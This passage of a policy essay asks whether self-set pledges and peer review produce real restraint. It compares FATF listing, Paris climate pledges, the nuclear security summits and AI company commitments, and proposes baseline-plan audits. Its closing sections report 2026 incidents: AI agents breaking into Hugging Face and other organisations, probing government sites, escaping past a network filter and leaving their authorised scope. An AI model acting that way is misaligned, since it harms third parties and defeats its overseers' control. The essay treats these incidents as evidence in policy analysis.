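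The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky used surveys of foreign businesses in Vietnam to test whether peer review affects companies. Few managers admit to bribery, so the survey listed several activities and asked only how many applied. A random half of the managers received a longer list that included bribery, and the difference between the two groups' averages gave an estimate of how common it was. After the OECD began a round of reviews focused on enforcement, bribery fell among companies from countries in its Anti-Bribery Convention. The comparison with companies from other countries rules out changes that affected every foreign business in Vietnam. It does not rule out the possibility that national prosecutors tightened enforcement at the same time, though they may have done so partly in response to the reviews.

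### The grey list and the banks

The FATF, which the G7 founded in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Since 2010 it has kept a "grey list" of countries that have serious gaps but have agreed on a plan to fix them, and a "black list" of the worst cases. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that a public rating can change policy when the organisation behind it is a credible judge and the rated countries compete for capital. She explained in a talk at UCLA that global banks use FATF listings to decide how to treat a country, so listed countries face delayed payments and higher costs. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she writes that local banks then press their own government to reform.

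Pakistan fits this account. While on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, it passed a series of laws on money laundering and terrorist financing and jailed leaders of militant groups. But it was also borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, whose conditions covered money laundering.

Comparisons between countries are similarly hard to interpret. Countries on the FATF's lists start with weaker laws and so have more left to pass, and an economic crisis can both drive away capital and prompt new laws. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a paper presented as work in progress, reports results that cast doubt on the explanation that listing works through market pressure. The lists may have worked mainly through embarrassment or fear of what the US Treasury would do next.

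Researchers disagree less about the laws themselves. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 per cent of states comply fully or largely with the rule to make money laundering a crime. But banks often fail to screen their customers as the law requires, and in field experiments rich countries were among the worst offenders. An AI list could similarly lead nearly every government to require tests by law while the tests remained poor.

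### When shaming backfires

The best-known danger of shaming states over human rights is that they respond with defiance. GPPi's research review *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* (2015) finds that shaming works on economically strong and weak states alike, and works best when local activists coordinate with foreign critics. It can backfire when the government persuades people that the criticism is neocolonial interference. Governments may also make concessions on one right and then restrict another. UChicago News' *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires* reports Terman's argument that shaming can make abuses worse.

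Criticism may also weaken the rule it is supposed to defend. If a stocktake named fifteen governments that had let companies release untested models, other governments might conclude that testing was optional. Tingley and Tomz mention this risk, which other scholars had raised, but did not test it in their experiments.

Governments that set their own pledges can avoid shame altogether by promising less. *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* (Fransen and Meckling, 2026) draws on interviews with 40 ministers, negotiators and experts who had worked on their countries' NDCs. Of the strategic aims they mentioned, 85 per cent concerned audiences abroad, such as attracting climate finance, gaining status or persuading bigger emitters to act. Most of these aims pushed pledges up, but credibility was the exception. One interviewee explained that an international commitment brings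 greater scrutiny, and that foreigners may not understand that a target was ambitious to begin with.

Large emitters and less democratic states were the most concerned about credibility. Fransen and Meckling had expected democracies to worry more, because voters can punish a broken promise. Their interviews suggest that leaders who expect to be out of office by the deadline worry less, while officials in a one-party state expect the same party to answer for the pledge decades later. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, and the link with emissions depends mainly on the very largest emitters.

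Pressure can also weaken a treaty. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns that it may lead countries to make pledges they can't or won't keep, which may then reduce confidence in the treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory groups behaved a little like this, since review raised players' pledges more than their contributions. Critics of a treaty therefore face a trade-off, since focusing on broken promises encourages cautious pledges and focusing on weak pledges encourages empty ones.

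### Would Washington or Beijing care?

If the pattern Fransen and Meckling describe in climate policy also holds for AI, a Chinese national AI commitment would probably be modest, and China would probably keep it. Foreign critics then could not accuse China of breaking its promise. Chinese citizens would hear little of the criticism and could not respond to it by voting, so pressure would have to come from other governments.

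In the United States, the effect of criticism depends heavily on who is president. Among Republicans in Tingley and Tomz's first experiment, foreign criticism of a government that had met its target raised approval by 5 points, while among Democrats it lowered approval by 9. A president who attacks "globalist regulation" might lose no support over a bad review and could even campaign on it. A Democratic successor would be more exposed. With shorter rounds, such as a new commitment every year, the president who made a pledge would still be in office to answer for it. That should discourage empty pledges but might also make pledges less ambitious.

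The United States and China each have few friends in a position to criticise them. States accepted more recommendations from the governments that armed them, but the United States is the world's largest arms exporter, so it mostly has this leverage over others rather than the reverse. Britain and Japan test models and signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026, yet both depend on American defence and American AI. China's partners in its World AI Cooperation Organization have as much reason to avoid criticising China. Harvard International Review adds that states may avoid punishing others for fear of drawing attention to their own shortcomings. That fear would restrain the critics who know most about frontier AI. Governments with no frontier developers have less to hide, but their criticism also carries less weight.

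A treaty could partly make up for allies' reluctance to criticize each other by choosing each state's reviewers at random and requiring them to ask the experts' questions. An ally could then ask an awkward question without seeming hostile. But the question would carry less information, since in Terman and Voeten's account, criticism from a friend counts because the friend didn't have to make it.

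The American and Chinese governments may care most about countries that have not yet decided whose AI to buy. *Champions and Pariahs*, a survey experiment in the United States, looked at how people in a third country react when one government criticises another over human rights. The criticism damaged the target's reputation and improved the critic's. If buyers in Brazil or Indonesia reacted the same way, American or Chinese developers could lose customers after a bad review. Each government would then also have a reason to attack the other's commitment at every meeting, which is the kind of shaming Terman finds least likely to work.

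### What could do the work of the banks

Pressure on companies might succeed where pressure on their governments fails. Taebi and Safari (2017) argue in *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of 'Shaming' as a Strategy* that the Paris Agreement depends heavily on large multinational corporations, and that shaming them is most morally defensible if it is also the most effective way to cut emissions. A handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they need chips, customers and capital. A public list of states with missing tests or unreported incidents could put pressure on companies in those states.

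| Substitute for the banks | Who would react to a listing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Chipmakers, cloud companies and lenders that finance data centres | The United States controls much of the supply, and China already faces export controls |
| Procurement | Ministries, hospitals and armies that buy AI | Buyers may prefer a better or cheaper model to a safer one |
| Insurance | Insurers of developers and of the businesses that use their models | Nobody can price a catastrophe that has never happened |
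| Market access | Regulators in large markets such as the European Union | Models used only inside a company never reach the market |

Access to chips is the closest parallel to the way banks use the grey list, because many countries compete for chips. If a country that hosts data centres went on the list and lenders charged one percentage point more interest on a $10 billion project there, the owner would pay about $100 million more a year and would have good reason to demand that the government license data centres properly. Such pressure could work well on host countries, whose cooperation a pause would need.

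Insurance would influence states less publicly. An insurer that covers a bank against cyberattacks wants to know which AI models have attacked other companies' systems. If a government reported incidents promptly, insurers could judge the country's developers individually. If it concealed them, insurers might charge all of those developers more. Reporting would then save companies money, so they would have less reason to lobby against it. Insurers would be more likely to exclude the worst accidents from their policies than to charge premiums that discouraged them.

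Governments control procurement and market access, and they can discriminate for political reasons or be accused of it. A rule that public hospitals will buy only independently tested models is easier to defend than a ban on models from a listed country. It would also let careful companies in badly governed states sell abroad by having their models tested elsewhere, whatever their own government did.

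Even the FATF has not used its lists against the strongest states. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible grade on transparency about who owns companies, but the task force put neither the United States nor China on either list from 2010 to 2025. Banks would have struggled to avoid the American financial system even if the United States had been listed, and many AI buyers would find it as hard to avoid both American and Chinese models.

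## Whether kept pledges show real restraint

Insurers and chipmakers might penalise a state that broke its AI commitment, but few would object to a state that kept a commitment requiring almost nothing. After a few rounds, a treaty secretariat could report that nine in ten states had kept their pledges, and supporters would cite the figure as proof that pledge-and-review works. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about how to interpret such compliance rates.

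### Easy pieces, few mistakes

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments tend to keep the treaties they sign. A ministry can't reassess every obligation each week, so officials follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. Negotiators also shape a treaty to suit the states that will join. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear treaty text, a lack of money or staff, or events outside the state's control. They therefore prefer discussion and technical help to punishment.

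They offered this as a working assumption because they doubted that anyone could measure compliance in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and no one could calculate a compliance rate from that record.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that most states comply with treaties, but argues that this may be because the treaties require little of them. It imagines a school board member who has cut her orchestras' rehearsals. She finds that they make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras in a district that rehearses fully, and decides that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

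Like Barrett, they think deeper promises need heavier punishment. In their model, two countries with 100 per cent tariffs agree to lower them, and each can gain by cheating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent. Governments that dislike enforcement will therefore mostly sign shallow treaties and keep them.

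The arms treaties Downs and colleagues examined partly fit this pattern. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. START is an exception because it cut warheads by 40 per cent with little enforcement, although Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of that.

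Chayes and Chayes mention in a footnote that members of the whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the quotas were so high that whale populations crashed. They still considered compliance a fair first approximation of whether a treaty works. That may be reasonable when states negotiate one rule for everyone. Under pledge-and-review, each state picks its own pledge, which makes the selection problem worse.

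### Two invented states

Suppose each state would emit 100 units without an agreement, and the states together would be best off if each emitted 60. The agreement therefore needs to cut each state's emissions by 40 units.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 98 | 70 |
| Result | 98 | 76 |
| Did it comply? | Yes | No, it missed by 6 |
| Share of the needed change it promised | 5% | 75% |
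| Share of the needed change it delivered | 5% | 60% |

A treaty among twenty states like A would have perfect compliance but deliver only a twentieth of what was needed. If all twenty were like B, every member would miss its pledge, but the treaty would deliver twelve times as much. Reviewers limited to judging whether a state carried out its own pledge, as they are under Paris, would praise A and criticise B.

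The result depends on the figure of 100, which nobody can observe. If a recession would have cut B's emissions to 80 anyway, the agreement changed them by only 4 units out of 20, or 20 per cent. If A would have emitted 97 without a pledge, it kept its pledge while emitting more than it would have otherwise. Neither correction changes the compliance figures.

AI also has no equivalent of the figure of 60, so reviewers could at best compare how far two states had moved, for instance in months of delay.

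### Paris after three rounds of pledges

Climate scientists have estimates for both figures. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that fully implementing the new NDCs would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, as summarised in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The UNFCCC secretariat, counting from 2019, estimates a cut of 6 per cent from 127 new NDCs covering 154 parties, or 9 per cent if the conditional parts also take effect (The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026)). Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) compares the secretariat's result with the cuts the IPCC considers necessary.

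| Who calculated | Base year | Pledged cut by 2035 | Cut needed for 1.5 °C | Cut needed to stay below 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP | 2025 | 11–15% | 45%, after a temporary overshoot | 24% |
| UNFCCC secretariat | 2019 | 6–9% | 60% | 37% |

By UNEP's figures, the pledged cuts are between a quarter and a third of what is needed for 1.5 °C. By the secretariat's, they are between a tenth and a seventh. Part of the difference arises because UNEP now measures against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100, since it considers the older path out of reach. Even with the conditional parts of the NDCs included, the gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new path and would have been 25 billion against the old one. The change of path made the gap 9 billion tonnes smaller without any government promising more. An AI stocktake that redefined its goal whenever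 governments missed it would likewise show smaller shortfalls.

Projected warming is another way to assess the same pledges. The UNEP figures below come from Mail & Guardian (2026), and the others from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| What governments do | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
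| Also meet long-term targets | 2.1 °C | 2.1 °C, or 1.9 °C if every announced target counts |

Climate pledges for the next decade would lower warming by only 0.1 or 0.2 °C compared with policies already in place. That could mean that governments are keeping their promises, or that they promised little beyond what they were already doing. The G20 offers some evidence for the second explanation. UNEP expects only six G20 members (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey) to meet their unconditional 2030 targets. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, points out that countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve. India, for example, will probably meet its target for emissions per unit of GDP while its total emissions rise. The European Union, which promised a 55 per cent cut from 1990 levels, is not among the six.

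The gap between pledges and policies has also narrowed. Mail & Guardian reports that the main reason is the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with current American policy, which removed a large unmet pledge from the total without any improvement in compliance.

Estimates of how much the withdrawal adds to projected warming vary around UNEP's earlier figure of 0.1 °C. Climate Action Tracker finds that removing the American pledge and net zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that UNEP's projection under pledges rose by 0.3 °C in a year, with "about half" of that, or around 0.15 °C, coming from dropping the American pledge. UNEP attributes the rest to revised estimates of past emissions. All these figures assume that American policy stays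 much as it is long after Trump leaves office.

The trend since 2015 looks much better. Before the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected global emissions in 2035 to be 20 to 48 per cent above their 2019 level, according to Greentech Lead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*. In December 2015 Climate Action Tracker projected 3.6 °C of warming under the policies of the time, 0.9 °C more than it does now. UNEP said last year that the Agreement had played a key role in lowering the projections (Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025)), whereas Barrett thought in 2016 that 25 years of climate negotiations had achieved almost nothing.

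Emissions grew more slowly after the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent since 2016. At the old rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher than the 58.4 billion UNEP estimates. But China's emissions had levelled off for a few years before the Agreement took effect, and the pandemic cut emissions in 2020. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, but much of the fall in the cost of solar power came from subsidies governments had introduced long before the Agreement.

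UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies. On average, measures in the electricity sector cut emissions by 9 per cent compared with what would have happened otherwise, and carbon prices were associated with cuts of 5 to 13 per cent. These are good estimates of what the policies achieved, but they don't establish whether governments adopted the policies because of the Paris Agreement.

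The depth test can still put limits on the answer. Projected warming had to fall by 1.6 °C, from 3.6 °C to 2 °C, and it has fallen by 0.9 °C, or 56 per cent of the required amount. If Paris caused all of that fall, it was a deep agreement. If it caused a third, it has delivered 19 per cent of the change needed for 2 °C and 14 per cent of that needed for 1.5 °C.

The timing doesn't suggest a strong ratchet. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, with projected warming under current policies slightly higher than in 2021. The latest round of NDCs left its projection of warming under the 2030 and 2035 pledges unchanged at 2.6 °C. UNEP head Inger Andersen said that governments had missed the Agreement's goals in all three rounds of pledges, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. If review and progression had been the main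 cause of the improvement, we would expect later rounds to keep lowering the projections.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2010 Barack Obama brought together leaders from 47 countries in Washington to discuss keeping plutonium and highly enriched uranium away from terrorists. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments brought pledges they had written themselves, which diplomats called "house gifts", and reported on them at later summits.

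States kept most of the pledges they made at the nuclear security summits. The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American non-profit groups, estimated that states had completed about 80 per cent of the 67 national pledges from 2010 within two years. The White House said in 2016 that states had carried out nearly three-quarters of the more than 260 pledges from the first three summits.

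Some of these pledges led to substantial changes. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012. Obama said in 2016 that countries had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, 3.8 tons in total, enough for 150 nuclear weapons. A foreign government can confirm that a shipment has arrived, so shipping material out is better evidence of restraint than passing a new regulation.

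A promise to host a workshop counted as much towards the fulfilment rate as a promise to give up bomb material. The American programme that removed much of the uranium dated from 2004, so some of it would have moved without the summits, though the deadlines probably sped up shipments. Ukraine also received American help to build a new research facility.

The national pledges also dealt mainly with civilian material, although more than four-fifths of the world's weapon-usable nuclear material is in military or other non-civilian hands. The 3.8 tons were about 0.2 per cent of a world stock of nearly 2,000 tonnes. That share may somewhat understate their importance, because a poorly guarded research reactor may tempt thieves more than a military depot. No government promised to stop making material for weapons, and India and Pakistan went on producing it. Governments mostly reported on their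 own progress, and Russia stayed away from the last summit. An AI treaty that covered commercial models but excluded military ones could likewise end with most pledges kept and the largest programmes untouched.

### What AI developers promised and did

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. These included testing new models before release, protecting model weights and publishing what their models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

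Those scores measure disclosure more than conduct, since a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also get zero. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of restraint, because none of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. According to the text on AGORA, a company commits in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the companies' risk management in 2025. The highest score was 35 per cent, for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The ratings assess the quality of the safety frameworks, so they can't show whether a framework ever stopped a company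 from developing or deploying a model.

The latest text commits its signatories to less. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The word "will" appears near the end, in a promise to meet regularly to set standards. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise just by attending the meetings.

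There is little public evidence that a self-set pledge has delayed a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping to make weapons. The rule placed a burden on the company, but there is no public sign that it postponed the release. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model from OpenAI to allow more safety tests, and the company released it in early August. The tests included retraining the model for harmful uses and checking the result against the thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. The delay lasted less than a month, and Altman didn't say that the framework had required it.

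The clearest case is OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at that level. In September the company confirmed the classification and limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI's own threshold therefore probably restricted what customers could do with Astra and may have delayed some of the work on it, but it did not stop the release, which began on 3 September.

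### Pledges or incidents?

By the time of that announcement, OpenAI also knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The table lists what happened before each 2026 pause and which published rule might explain the pause.

| What stopped | What had just happened | Published rule that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August: internal Astra work without stronger controls | The Hugging Face break-in; tests of Astra's hacking ability | Safeguards during development at the Critical level |
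| OpenAI, August: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until the 28th | The Hugging Face break-in | Possibly the same rule |
| Anthropic, summer: outside hacking tests, and for several weeks some riskier training | Its models' breaches of three organisations | None that clearly required it |
| OpenAI, September: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape past a network filter | None that clearly required it |

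*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped some work that summer, although in February it had weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August along with plans to change its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In that case, the incident led to a change in the pledge. The Associated Press traced the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, rather than to the one that got past the filter, but an incident caused it either way.

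A fifth case is harder to classify. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company had promised to test its models and act on the results, and it seems to have done so. But it decided about a week after the September escape, when releasing a model with that fault would have been hard to defend.

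The pledges may still have contributed. A company with a safety framework has staff who look for dangerous abilities and managers who expect to hear about them, so it may react faster when something goes wrong. But OpenAI might have paused in August without any framework, since its agents had just attacked another company and it faced lawsuits and political anger. The evidence suggests that incidents were the immediate cause of most of the pauses, with Astra's restrictions as the main exception. That evidence comes almost entirely from the companies' own accounts, and they have an interest in appearing to follow their rules.

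The difference matters for a treaty because, if incidents cause restraint, governments would get it only after harm or a near miss, and it would fade as people forgot. OpenAI restarted its largest run about six weeks after the break-in. An effective pledge should stop a model before anything goes wrong, and the public record contains hardly any examples of this.

### Records that would settle it

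Reviewers lack evidence of what each developer planned before a pledge or an incident changed its plans. Developers have plans that set training dates, computing budgets and target release dates. A treaty could require each large developer to file these plans every January with a trusted auditor, who would keep them secret and record every later change, its date and the reason given.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. In April the model crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework. On 10 May a rival's agents escape from a test, and the company releases its model on 1 September. If minutes from an April meeting show that the company had already moved the release to 1 August, the pledge accounts for two months of the delay and the incident for at most one. If nobody mentioned a delay until 11 May, the incident is the likelier cause. The auditor would also have to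 discount ordinary delays, such as three weeks if the company's releases usually slip by that much for technical reasons.

A company that knew its plan would become the baseline might exaggerate it, as a government can exaggerate its forecast under a business-as-usual target. It could file plans for three large training runs, cancel two and claim credit for restraint. The auditor could check the plan against chip orders, electricity contracts and forecasts given to investors. Exaggerating those would cost the company money or expose it to lawsuits.

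Comparing developers that adopt a testing pledge with those that don't would also help. If the average time between training and release rose from three months to five in the first group and from three to four in the second, the pledge would account for about one month of the increase, and something that slowed both groups would account for the other. But cautious developers are more likely to make pledges, and there are so few frontier developers that a single unusual model could change the result.

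Auditors could apply the same method to governments by collecting draft laws and budgets from before the treaty. If a testing law was already in parliament when a state included it in its national AI commitment, the treaty deserves little credit for it, unless the pledge later prevented its repeal. Auditors would need the first plans before the first round of pledges, because a company or ministry asked afterwards what it would have done has a strong incentive to overstate its restraint.
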